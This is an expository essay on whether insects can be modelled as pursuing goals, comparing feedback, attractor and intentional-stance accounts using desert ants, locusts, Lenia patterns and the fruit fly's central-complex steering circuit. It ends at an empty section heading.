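# Formal models of goal-directed behaviour, and whether insects can be modelled as pursuing goals

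## The question and the ideas it needs

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on reaching or keeping some outcome. Biologists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have tried to formalise the idea, and they disagree about how. Some models treat a goal as a state that a system returns to after a disturbance. Others treat it as a quantity that the system accumulates. Still others measure how well assuming a goal predicts what the system does. Insects are a good test for these models because they find food, return to nests and learn from reward, and their brains are small enough for neuroscientists to trace some of the circuits responsible cell by cell.

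The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* shows where the difficulty lies. It lives on the open salt pans of Tunisia, where foragers search alone for arthropods killed by the heat. A foraging run can cover more than 1 km and last over an hour, according to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*. The ant takes a winding path out but returns in a straight line. Müller and Wehner (1988) explain in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis* that it does this by continually tracking its position relative to home (path integration). If it arrives and finds no entrance, it runs in increasingly large loops and keeps returning to the spot where the nest should be according to its path integration.

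We can naturally describe the ant as wanting to reach its nest, or as obeying a few simple rules: keep a record of the distance and direction home, walk until the record runs out, then search in loops. The second description fits the search well. *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations* accurately reconstructs the observed search patterns, although the same account describes living ants as much more adaptable than any model.

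An experiment distinguishes the two descriptions. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when an experimenter carries an ant from a food site to its nest entrance. The nest smells as usual, the small landmarks around it are in place, and nestmates are rushing in and out. Yet the ant hurries away in the direction that would have led home from the food, and covers the distance remaining on its record. The record returns to zero only when the ant is inside the nest.

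An animal that simply wanted to be at the nest would have walked in. But the rule the ant follows uses a stored direction and distance, which normally represent where the nest is. So the experiment shows that the word "goal" was too vague from the start, and it does not fully support the second description.

### Three claims in one word

"The ant's goal is the nest" can be a claim about **function**, that evolution favoured returning to the nest because ants that got home fed their colonies, and better-fed colonies left more offspring. This is a claim about history, so it can be true whatever goes on inside the ant today.

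A behaviour's function can also differ from what the behaviour tracks. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that the plankton respond to light intensity, but the benefit to their ancestors came from something else that varies with light. Wright thought it was oxygen, though Okasha thinks escape from predators is more likely.

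The sentence about the ant can also be a claim about **prediction**, that the behaviour is predictable as if it aimed at an outcome. An observer who assumes that a laden ant is heading home will be right on most days, but an assumption can predict well for the wrong reasons. *Portia* spiders, which are not insects, take long detours around obstacles to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way. They look over the terrain first, and seem to plan. Experiments that Okasha reports found that the spider picks its direction at each moment by whether horizontal lines are present in its field of view, and that this is enough to produce the most direct route. An observer who assumed a plan would have predicted the route correctly but been wrong about how the spider found it.

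The final claim, about **representation**, is that something inside the animal represents the outcome and guides its action. In Okasha's simple account, an inner state stands for the goal, and the system compares that goal with its actual state and then acts to change the actual state. This does not require consciousness. The ant comes close to meeting this description. According to *The architecture of the desert ant's navigational toolkit*, an ant on its second trip to a food site continuously compares its current vector with a remembered one and walks until the two match.

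If the displaced ant represents an outcome, that outcome is the end of a vector, not a hole in the ground with a familiar smell and nestmates around it. Establishing that an insect has a representation is therefore not enough, because we also need to know what it represents. This ant may represent an outcome without wanting to reach the nest.

### States, policies and local rules

A **state** describes everything about a system and its surroundings at one moment that affects what happens next. The homing ant's state might consist of its position, the direction it faces, the distance *d* and direction *θ* of its home vector, and whether it is carrying food.

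A **policy** is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, or state. The probability of action *a* in state *s* is usually written π(*a* | *s*), and the probabilities for any one state add up to 1. A crude policy for the ant would give a probability near 1 to "step in direction *θ*" as long as *d* is above zero, and would spread the probability over many directions once *d* reaches zero, so that the ant searches. This policy correctly predicts that an ant put down at the entrance with 20 m still on its home vector will run 20 m.

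A policy describes an animal's behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it. Two animals could have the same policy even if one relies on a fixed set of responses and the other works out the consequences of each step. This is one reason Okasha considers observed behaviour a poor guide to goals. The same behaviour is consistent with many different goals, or with none.

At a lower level is a **local rule**, by which a part changes using only information available at that part, with no access to the overall result. Barbara Webb, who builds robot and computer models of insect behaviour, gives the example of a crawling maggot in *The minds of insects*. The maggot moves by waves of contraction that pass along its body. The springiness and damping of its segments can produce these coordinated waves with only local feedback, so no part of the animal has to represent the whole wave. Learning can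 also follow a local rule, with a single connection between two brain cells changing according to the activity around it.

The **intentional stance** is at the other extreme. It is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The observer first decides to treat the system as rational, then works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have given its place in the world, and finally predicts that it will act on those beliefs to serve those desires. Dennett contrasted this with two strategies that take more work. In the physical stance, the observer predicts from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics, and in the design stance, from what the system is built to do.

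The intentional stance at first gives the wrong prediction for the displaced ant, since an ant that wants to reach its nest and is standing at the entrance should go in. A defender can correct the prediction by crediting the ant with a false belief that the nest is 20 m further on. But this belief plays the same role as the home vector, and the defender added it after seeing the result. When beliefs can be adjusted this freely, successful prediction is weak evidence of anything inside the animal. This would not trouble Dennett, because on his view, as Okasha presents it, no sharp line separates real beliefs and desires from "as if" ones, and the only question is whether the stance is useful.

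### Literally true, useful or mistaken

When someone says that an organism has a goal, Okasha asks whether the statement is literally true, a useful heuristic, or a mistake that comes from treating animals as if they were human. His answer depends on who is making the statement and why.

Mid-twentieth-century biologists wanted to treat goals as an objective feature of life. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh coined the word **teleonomy** for the end-directedness of organisms, so that biologists could discuss it without implying that evolution follows a plan. Ernst Mayr then described a teleonomic process as one that an evolved program guides to an endpoint encoded in the program. A salmon's migration, for example, ends at the stream where the fish hatched. Because the program exists before the process begins, the endpoint does not have to cause the events that lead to it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel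 objected that evolution also programmed the knee reflex, which nobody thinks has a goal. He preferred to define goal-directedness by how a system responds to disturbance.

Okasha finds both accounts inadequate. Gene activity depends so heavily on surroundings that "program" is at best a metaphor for the genome, and behaviour alone cannot identify the goal of a salmon whose home stream has dried up. He also doubts that the processes called goal-directed form a unified class. They include a tadpole turning into a frog, a body holding its temperature and a bird migrating, and explaining one of these does not help explain the others. Perhaps people group them only because they all bring to mind someone trying to do something. He concludes that goal-directedness is an objective property only if these processes share some inner mechanism, and that the best candidate is an inner representation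 of the endpoint.

Students of animal behaviour usually mean something narrower, namely behaviour that stems from states like beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks some non-human animals probably do literally have such states, because they share ancestry with humans and have similar brains, but that attributing them is plainly mistaken in cases like *Portia*. Some philosophers hold that beliefs require language, which would rule out every animal but humans. *Invertebrate Minds* points out that if this test also decided who matters morally, human infants would not matter.

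In evolutionary biology, talk of goals is mostly shorthand. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may explain that they "want" the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha considers this literally false, since the bee "does not really want anything" and is following its hormones. Yet he thinks the shorthand is worth keeping. We attribute wants to a whole organism rather than to individual traits, as we do with functions, so saying what an organism wants assumes that its traits work towards a single end. Okasha calls this unity of purpose, and an organism can lack it. An ant carrying the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. Being eaten kills the ant but gets the fluke into a sheep, where it needs to be, so a biologist who insisted that the infected ant had one goal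 would fail to understand its behaviour.

The conclusion that bees lack wants is the least secure part of this. It assumes that a bee's nervous system is too simple for wants and that its behaviour is too rigid, and Okasha offers no experiment for either premise. Claims that an insect's behaviour is rigid deserve some suspicion. The digger wasp became famous for repeating one routine endlessly, but Keijzer (2013) shows that endless repetition was never the standard result.

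### Insects as the model agents

Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the simplicity of insects. In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), he argues that the concept of an agent applies more consistently if the standard cases are simple systems governed by feedback, such as insects. Philosophers have traditionally taken a competent adult human as the standard case and asked how far other things resemble it. On his view, people are agents only by extension, as countries and corporations are.

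The argument depends on what economists mean by an agent, which *The Economic Agent* (Ross 2012) sets out. An agent's preferences must be complete, so that it can rank any two options, and transitive, so that if it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it also prefers *x* to *z*. A utility function then represents these preferences by assigning higher numbers to preferred options. The agent's choices must also be consistent, so that if it gives up *y* to get *x*, it never gives up *x* to get *y*. The definition does not require an agent to have a brain, plans or feelings.

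People often fail to meet the requirement of consistent preferences. Decades of experiments by behavioural economists have shown that they reverse their preferences over time, and on a strict reading, a person whose preferences change has become a different agent. Over a lifetime, a person therefore looks more like a country of many agents than a single decision-maker. Ross (2006) argues in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves* that insects raise no such complication, and that a whole insect maps fairly neatly onto one agent. This argument depends on insects making consistent choices, which has to be tested empirically.

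An obvious objection is that Ross's standard for agency is so low that feedback alone meets it. He counts starfish, which have no brains, as perfectly respectable agents because they pursue prey and flee predators in sensible ways. A thermostat would seem to qualify too, because it never acts to replace the set temperature with a worse one.

Ross can accept most of this, because he treats the agent as a modelling device, justified by helping economists predict and explain. But then his argument supports only the claim about prediction. Modelling an ant successfully as an economic agent doesn't show whether anything in the ant represents the nest.

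The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the unity condition. A thermostat fails it, since one mechanism already explains everything it does. The desert ant is harder to classify. Its straight run and its widening loops are different procedures, and "it is trying to get home" unifies them, but the same description does not fit when the ant runs away from its own nest entrance.

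### The parts of an insect brain

Researchers have to look inside an insect to find out what it represents. A brain consists largely of neurons, cells that carry electrical signals, and one neuron influences the next at a junction called a **synapse**. At most synapses, the first neuron releases a chemical that makes the second more or less active. The strength of a synapse is the size of that effect, and changing it is one of the main ways brains store what they learn.

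**Dopamine** is one of the chemicals that neurons release. In insects, particular groups of dopamine neurons respond to rewards or punishments, and the dopamine they release changes the strength of nearby synapses. Dopamine can therefore act as a teaching signal, although it carries no description of what the animal was trying to achieve.

Two regions of the insect brain matter most for questions about goals. The **central complex**, which lies across the middle of the brain, keeps track of direction and controls steering. The **mushroom bodies**, one on each side, link smells and sights with reward and punishment. Roughly speaking, this is how an insect learns what is worth approaching.

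Insects do all of this with very few neurons. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium of laboratories reported 139,255 neurons in the brain of one adult female fruit fly, which it had mapped from electron-microscope images. In a 2001 review of bee cognition, Randolf Menzel and Martin Giurfa gave a figure of about 960,000 for the honeybee.

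## Goals as states a system returns to

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) set out how a mechanism could pursue a target, long before anyone could trace the neurons of an insect. The seven-page essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

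### Control by error

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation in space or time to something else. They concede that this definition is vague, but it does distinguish, for example, a clock from a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. The clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final position, whereas the torpedo's own mechanism directs it towards its target.

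The torpedo relies on **negative feedback**, meaning the size of its remaining error controls what it does next. Engineers now describe such a system using a reference value *r* (where it should be) and a measured value *m* (where its sensors place it). The error is *e* = *r* − *m*, and the corrective action is whatever the system does to shrink *e*.

Suppose a system corrects a fixed multiple *K* of its error *e* at each step, so that the next error is (1 − *K*)*e*. With *K* = 0.5, an error of 10 becomes 5 and then 2.5. With *K* = 1.5, the system overshoots, but the errors still shrink in size, from 10 to −5 to 2.5. With *K* = 2.5, they grow from 10 to −15 to 22.5, so the system never reaches its goal even though every correction is in the right direction.

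The 1943 essay describes this failure in a machine that chases a moving light and swings further past it each time. It compares the machine to a patient with a damaged cerebellum. When asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the patient swings the hand more and more widely until the water spills. The essay suggests from this similarity that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

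Some purposeful acts are too fast to correct once they have started. A frog strikes at a fly in less time than a signal would take to travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues classify such strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are compatible only if the frog's view of the fly before the strike counts as the signal from the goal.

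The displaced desert ant is a harder case. Its reference value is a home vector of zero, its measured value is the vector it currently holds, and walking reduces the difference. When the ant is at its own nest entrance, its measured error may still be 20 m, and it acts on that error. The feedback model therefore predicts the run away from the nest without added assumptions. But the measured value is inside the ant, and the 1943 method deliberately ignores internal organisation and studies only inputs and outputs. An observer who followed that method strictly would have to infer the home vector from the ant's mistakes.

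### Goals as attractors

A goal lies in the future, and future events cannot cause present ones. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes how mystical goals therefore seem to a scientist trained on Newton. Dynamical systems theory removes this difficulty. A dynamical system has a set of possible states and a rule that determines how the system changes, based only on its present state. Some of these rules still lead from many different starting states to the same state.

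*Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) defines an **attractor** as a region of states that a system can enter but not leave. The simplest attractor is a single point. An attractor's **basin** is the surrounding set of states from which the system moves into the attractor.

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) proposes that a goal is a particular kind of attractor. He argues that this explains all the features by which earlier writers tried to recognise goal-directed behaviour. Equifinality means reaching the same end from different starting points, which happens when those points share a basin. Persistence means resuming the approach after a disturbance, which the system does as long as the disturbance leaves it inside the basin. Plasticity means being able to arrive by different routes, and a basin usually contains many. Negative feedback occurs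 close to a point attractor, where any small deviation produces a change in the opposite direction.

Heylighen's remaining feature, concerted action, applies to systems with many parts. If the attractor is a condition on all the parts at once, they have to change together for the system to reach it.

An attractor that a system can never leave is too strict a model of most animal goals. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) uses this strict model. It allows an individual's goal to depend on the history of the individual and its environment, but requires the individual to stay at the goal forever after reaching it, and the goal to stay the same. A foraging ant reaches its nest and leaves again. The biologist E. S. Russell's criteria, which appear in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, fit the ant better. Under these criteria, action normally stops when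 the animal reaches the goal and usually continues if it does not.

*Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* points out that the only true equilibrium for a living organism is death, and replaces the strict definition of an attractor with a degree of attractiveness. If we picture an attractor as a valley, its width makes it easy to enter and its depth makes it hard to leave. Under this looser definition, a nest can strongly attract an ant in the evening without holding it permanently.

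### A worked example: turning towards a heading

Consider an animal that wants only to face in a certain direction. Let *h* be its heading and *g* its goal angle, both measured relative to the world, and suppose that it turns at the rate

d*h*/d*t* = *k* sin(*g* − *h*),

where *k* is a positive number giving its fastest rate of turn. Neurons in the fly's central complex produce a turning signal of roughly this shape. If *g* stays constant, the error *e* = *g* − *h* changes at the rate

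d*e*/d*t* = −*k* sin *e*.

The animal stops turning when sin *e* = 0, which happens at an error of 0° (facing the goal) and at 180° (facing directly away). A heading is stable if the animal returns to it after a small disturbance. Near 0°, sin *e* is almost equal to *e* in radians, so d*e*/d*t* ≈ −*ke*. The error shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, so the heading *h* = *g* is stable. Near 180°, the error is *e* = 180° + *δ*, where *δ* is a small deviation. Then sin *e* = −sin *δ*, which gives d*δ*/d*t* ≈ +*kδ*. The deviation grows, so the opposite heading is unstable.

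The animal turns in the direction that reduces its error, whether the error lies between 0° and 180° or between 0° and −180°. The basin of attraction of *g* therefore includes every heading except its exact opposite. Two animals that start at errors of +120° and −120° will reach the same heading by turning in opposite directions, so a system with a single variable can show both equifinality and plasticity.

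The equation also has an exact solution, in which tan(*e*/2) shrinks by a constant proportion in each unit of time. This gives the time the animal needs to come within 10° of its goal. With *k* set at 100° per second for illustration, the results are:

| Error | sin *e* | Initial rate of turn | Time to come within 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 17° per second | already there |
| 90° | 1 | 100° per second | 1.4 seconds |
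| 170° | 0.17 | 17° per second | 2.8 seconds |
| 179° | 0.02 | 1.7° per second | 4.1 seconds |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | never |

So the animal turns no faster at an error of 170° than at 10°, and it turns fastest when the goal is directly to one side. An animal facing directly away from the goal does not turn at all. In practice this matters little, because any slight wobble will start a turn.

A steady disturbance reveals more, because it shifts the resting point away from the goal. If a side wind twists the animal at a constant 50° per second, its heading settles where its own turning cancels the wind's effect, at sin *e* = −0.5, or 30° past the goal. If the wind twists it at more than 100° per second, there is no resting point and the animal spins.

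The two models describe the 30° case differently. In the feedback model, the goal is still *g*, and the animal is failing to reach it. In the attractor model, if we count the wind as part of the system, the goal has moved to *g* + 30° and the animal is reaching it. Seeing where the animal settles is not enough to tell these descriptions apart; an observer would also have to change the wind or find *g* in the brain.

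### Locusts and the balance of nutrients

A locust has to regulate at least two quantities at once, because it needs protein to build tissue and carbohydrate for energy. Chambers, Simpson and Raubenheimer (1995) tested whether young locusts regulate both. They gave each group of locusts a different pair of artificial foods, with the two foods in a pair differing in protein and carbohydrate content, and measured how much the locusts ate of each. The groups ate different amounts of the individual foods but converged on the same intake of protein and carbohydrate. Nutrition researchers call this combination an **intake target**.

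Suppose, as an invented example, that a locust's target is 60 mg of protein and 80 mg of carbohydrate. One food is 30% protein and 10% carbohydrate, and the other is 10% protein and 30% carbohydrate. The locust hits the target exactly by eating 125 mg of the first and 225 mg of the second. If the first food is diluted to half strength, the locust has to eat 250 mg of it and still 225 mg of the other. If it kept to its old portions, it would get only about 41 mg of protein and 74 mg of carbohydrate. Eating equal amounts of both foods would miss the target with either pair. Convergence on the same intake across different pairs is therefore good evidence that the locusts correct what they eat, because neither fixed portions nor random feeding would achieve it.

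The locust case also shows that an animal may be able to return to a target state from only some starting points. A locust cannot undo eating protein. If it has eaten too much relative to carbohydrate, it can restore the balance only by eating more carbohydrate, and if it has already passed the day's protein target, it cannot return to it. It also cannot reach the target by mixing two foods that are both too rich in protein. The basin of attraction therefore depends on the available foods as well as on the locust.

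A locust that converges on the target does not have to represent it. Two separate appetites would be enough, with one falling as protein accumulates and the other as carbohydrate does. Each would be a feedback loop with its own reference value, and the target would be the point where both appetites are satisfied. The experiment supports the previous section's claim about prediction but does not settle the claim about representation.

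### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl also returns to one place. It reaches the bottom from any point on the sides, by many routes, and rolls back after a push unless the push sends it over the rim. It has equifinality, plasticity and persistence, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

A pendulum hung in thick syrup, where drag stops it from swinging past the bottom, obeys the same equation as the steering animal's error, with different letters. If *θ* is the pendulum's angle from its lowest point, then d*θ*/d*t* = −*c* sin *θ*, where *c* depends on its weight, its length and the drag. The pendulum has the same stable point and the same unstable one, where it is balanced upside down. With *c* equal to *k*, it would reproduce every row of the table, so any difference between the animal and the pendulum must lie outside the equation.

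One response is to add a condition that goal-directed systems meet and the ball does not. Another is to accept the ball as a very simple case of goal-directedness.

### Requiring a supply of energy

Rosenblueth and colleagues had a condition of the first kind. They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from the immediate input or stays outside the object. They hold that only active behaviour can be purposeful. The ball gets its energy from whoever pushes it, so its behaviour is passive and has no purpose. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird uses energy in the air. This implies that a bird soaring home to its nest has no purpose while it soars.

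Heylighen requires the attractor to be **far from equilibrium**, meaning that the system needs a continuing flow of energy or matter to stay there. A ball at the bottom of a bowl stays put without any such flow, but a locust dies if it stops eating. He argues that attractors resilient enough to count as goals tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, and that the resulting self-maintaining networks are an abstract model of the first goal-directed systems.

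This condition excludes the ball, but it admits other systems that look no more purposeful. A candle flame also needs a continuing supply of fuel, and it recovers its shape after a draught. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) argue that the condition may also exclude too much. They point out that Heylighen excludes the ball because its return is not "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness", and they give the example of a system that has no energy at all.

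Cool and colleagues used Lenia, a computer simulation on a grid of cells. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1, and the same rule updates every cell from the values around it. Some starting patterns hold together and glide across the grid. They placed four of these patterns in ten environments containing blind regions, from which no information reached the surrounding cells. They started each pattern in 360 directions and ran it for 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blind regions or move along their edges, although the rule includes no instruction to avoid them. The fourth usually broke up when it reached one.

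To find out why, they put a small blind patch at each point of each pattern's body. Patches on the right flank made the pattern turn left, and patches on the left made it turn right. Large turns happened only when the pattern was badly distorted and slow to recover, and the patches that caused them lay next to places where a patch was fatal. Cool and colleagues conclude that the patterns turn when a disturbance pushes them near the edge of their basin. Patterns that survive regain their shape but not their original direction, which the researchers call partial equifinality. The steering animal shows a different kind of partial equifinality, because after a push it regains its heading but not its position.

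Cool and colleagues suggest that if the patterns have a goal, it is to keep their shape. They would drop the energy condition and rank all systems on one scale according to the structure of their attractors, with the ball at the simple end. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that the geometry of basins can support such a general measure. They also tested only four patterns and one type of disturbance. Their experiment shows that fairly complex avoidance can come from nothing more than a tendency to recover a shape. It cannot refute Heylighen, because someone who thinks that goals require energy can accept every result and still deny that the patterns have goals.

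### Looking at the parts, or at the surroundings

*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* argues for another repair, in which a system must arrive at the same result under varied circumstances and different parts of it must work together to do so. The ball has no parts that cooperate in getting it to the bottom, whereas an ant's eyes, legs and memory all contribute to getting it home. This requirement matches how biologists sort cases, but it leaves open how much cooperation is enough. The paper also allows that a system's goals can be independent of its survival, or even work against it, so survival cannot be the test of whether the parts are cooperating.

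*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) connects agency with accepting short-term stress or frustration in favour of long-term gains. For this ability to belong to the system itself, it can depend on knowledge acquired through experience and spread across the relationships among the system's parts. A slow ball does not show this ability, because it rolls into the nearest dip and stays there even if there is a deeper one just over the ridge. The steering animal does not show it either, because its error never increases on the way to *g*. An insect that turned away from its goal to get round an obstacle would be a better candidate, provided that no simpler rule explained the detour.

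Biologist Daniel McShea and philosopher Gunnar Babcock instead argue that direction comes from an external field, a larger structure that surrounds an object and guides it back when it strays. For example, a bacterium swimming up a food gradient is guided by the gradient wherever it wanders. The account needs no representation in the bacterium. But gravity and the sides of a bowl also form a larger structure that guides a ball, so requiring a field does not by itself rule out counting the ball as goal-directed.

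Babcock and McShea (2022) also hold that genuine teleological explanation, which explains behaviour by its end, requires other outcomes to be possible. If a lion always caught the gazelle, it would have no need to try. This condition excludes a ball in a deep, still bowl, which has only one outcome. But a ball in a shallow bowl on a moving train might easily fall out, and that risk does not seem to give it a goal.

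The field account explains the desert ant less well. The displaced ant runs away from its nest despite every local sign that it has arrived. It still depends on its surroundings, because it takes compass bearings from the sky. But the sky looks the same to an ant with 20 m left on its home vector as to one with none, and only the first runs, so the difference between them is internal.

### Restoring a state and anticipating one

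López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think that the search for a better attractor overlooks where the standards that govern a system's persistence come from. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, they write, but these standards have different sources. A person chooses the thermostat's temperature, whereas a cell produces the organisation it has to maintain and stops existing if it fails. If we call something an agent whenever an observer can find a state it prefers, we can't distinguish these cases.

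They therefore separate goal-directedness from agency. They define goal-directedness as maintenance that favours the system's continued viability, which can include the kind of compensation Heylighen describes. In their view, a system has agency when it also uses an anticipatory structure of its own to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. The 1943 essay made a related distinction between feedback that involves prediction and feedback that does not. An amoeba merely follows the source it is reacting to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be.

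On this view, an insect does not count as an agent just because it restores its heading. An experimenter would also have to show that it acts on what it expects. Because even an anti-aircraft predictor can forecast, the anticipation must also come from the system's own organisation, which is much harder to test than whether an animal returns to a state. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their list of observable signs provisional.

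Goals also have to end, and Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* describes them as transient attractors, which form within the loop of sensing and moving and shape behaviour while they last. Each goal is part of a network of means and ends, and the network as a whole is connected to the animal's maintenance of its own sensorimotor organisation. This account fits the ant much better than a permanent resting place does, since the ant's goal is to reach food for part of a trip and to get home for the rest. It also gives a reason to exclude the ball, which has no organisation of its own to maintain.

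If goals are connected to self-maintenance, a biologist may be unable to tell from an animal's movement alone whether it has a goal. The fluke-infected ant's climb up a blade of grass has a clear end point, but it leads to the ant being eaten. Barandiaran and Rama can treat the climb as a disturbance of the ant's organisation rather than as one of its goals, but then two climbs with the same dynamics could differ in whether they have a goal.

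The steering equation does not describe how a transient goal starts and ends, because the modeller supplies the value of *g*. In a real insect, some part of the brain has to store the goal angle and compare it with the current heading, and the angle has to change when the ant stops searching for food and heads home.

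## How a fly's brain compares its heading with a goal

In the steering equation from the previous section, an animal turns at a rate proportional to sin(*g* − *h*), where *g* is its goal angle and *h* its heading. Horst Mittelstaedt suggested in 1962 that an insect's brain might control its heading in roughly this way. Two laboratories have since published evidence that cells in the central complex of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* do so. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, traced the heading and goal signals to the cells that compare them. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, also examined how the circuit responds when a fly faces away from its goal. "Allocentric" means relative to the world and "egocentric" means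 relative to the body. The brain has to convert one into the other because a fly steers by turning to its left or right.

The fly compares its heading with its goal mainly through four types of cell. EPG cells signal the fly's heading, and FC2 cells signal a goal angle. PFL3 cells receive both signals and drive left or right turns, while PFL2 cells speed up the turn when the fly is facing well away from its goal.

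### An angle as a bump of activity

The fly's brain represents an angle with an array of cells. Each EPG cell has a preferred heading and is most active when the fly faces that way. At any moment, the cells that prefer headings close to the current one are the most active, so a graph of activity along the array has a single hump. Neuroscientists call this hump a **bump**, and its position gives the angle. EPG cells fill a ring-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body, and their bump travels around the ring as the fly turns.

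The bump's position for a given heading is arbitrary. With the same landmark straight ahead, one fly may have its bump at the top of the ring and another at the bottom. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* therefore uses "compass" only to mean that each neuron corresponds to the same direction in the surroundings throughout the behaviour.

EPG cells also produce two copies of the bump in the protocerebral bridge, which is shaped like a handlebar. There, a set of connecting cells called Δ7 gives the bump the shape of a cosine curve. A cell with preferred heading *x* then receives an input of cos(*h* − *x*), which is 1 when the fly faces *x*, 0 when it faces at right angles to *x*, and −1 when it faces directly away. (A negative value here means less than the average input.)

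A cosine curve can be represented by an arrow whose length is the curve's height and whose direction is the position of its peak. Adding two such curves gives a third, whose arrow is found by laying the first two arrows end to end. Two curves of height 1 add up to a curve of height 2 if their peaks coincide, and cancel out if their peaks are 180° apart. The circuit uses the height of the sum as a measure of how closely two angles agree.

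In *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) mapped the synapses between neurons (a connectome) for the roughly 3,000 neurons of the central complex in one five-day-old female. FC2 cells lie in the fan-shaped body, which has columns arranged from left to right that together cover all 360°. A PFL3 cell receives heading signals in the bridge and goal signals in one column of the fan-shaped body. It sends output to either the left or the right lateral accessory lobe, where it contacts neurons that run down to the nerve cord and control steering.

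In Mussells Pires and colleagues' version of the wiring, each column contains one PFL3 cell that projects to the left and one that projects to the right. Both cells receive the same goal input, but they receive the heading from different parts of the bridge, so the heading bump reaches them shifted in opposite directions.

### Deriving the turning signal

Let angles increase clockwise, so that a right turn increases *h*. Suppose that each PFL3 group has *N* cells with preferred angles *x* spread evenly around the circle, and that the wiring shifts the heading by an angle *s*. The inputs to the cells at position *x* are

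right: cos(*h* + *s* − *x*) + cos(*g* − *x*)

left: cos(*h* − *s* − *x*) + cos(*g* − *x*).

If each group only added up its inputs, both totals would be zero whatever the heading and goal, because a cosine curve sampled evenly around the circle sums to zero. The cells therefore need a nonlinear response, meaning one that is not proportional to their input, and squaring is the easiest to work with.

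Squaring the right-hand input gives cos²(*h* + *s* − *x*) + cos²(*g* − *x*) + 2 cos(*h* + *s* − *x*) cos(*g* − *x*). Over the whole circle, each squared term averages ½. The product term equals cos(*h* + *s* − *g*) plus a second cosine that averages zero. Summing over the *N* cells, and doing the same on the left, gives the totals

*R* = *N*[1 + cos(*h* + *s* − *g*)]

*L* = *N*[1 + cos(*h* − *s* − *g*)].

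Subtracting one from the other gives the turning signal:

*R* − *L* = 2*N* sin *s* sin(*g* − *h*).

This is the steering equation, where *k* now depends on the number of cells, the size of the shift and how strongly the body responds. If the fly faces left of its goal, shifting the heading clockwise brings it closer to the goal angle, so the right-hand cells become more active and the fly turns right. When *h* = *g*, the two shifted headings lie equally far from the goal on either side, so the left and right totals are equal. The fly then holds its heading, which the previous section showed to be stable.

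### Where the real circuit differs

Squaring would make a cell fire hard in response to a strongly negative input, whereas a real neuron falls silent. Mussells Pires and colleagues instead fitted a curve that stays near zero for low inputs and then bends upwards into an almost straight line. They also found that the goal input had 0.63 times the weight of the heading input. Neither change moves the resting point, because the left and right totals must still match when the fly faces its goal, as long as the cells on both sides respond in the same way and their shifts mirror each other.

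The idealised derivation works for almost any shift, and estimates of the real one have varied. Hulse and colleagues put it at about 90°, which Westeinde and colleagues revised to 67.5°. The wiring that Mussells Pires and colleagues used also has an average shift of 67.5°, but they got 48° when they fitted the shift to electrical recordings instead. They suggest that errors in estimating each cell's preferred heading may explain the difference.

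There are also only 24 PFL3 cells, with unevenly spaced preferred headings. The angles that Mussells Pires and colleagues list imply shifts of 52.5°, 67.5° or 82.5°, depending on the column. Yet when they put these angles into their model, turning stopped at the goal on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06°. Real flies are much less accurate, and the researchers had to add noise to the model's goal input to match them. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* likewise found that several wiring patterns, including one simpler than the fly's, produce the required difference between left and right.

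The connectome does not show the electrical junctions between neurons or the effects of slower chemical signals, and it leaves out most of the left lateral accessory lobe. It also shows which cells connect but not what they do when the fly walks. For example, researchers had proposed from the wiring that PFL2 cells make a fly walk forward faster, which turned out to be wrong.

### Rotating the surroundings

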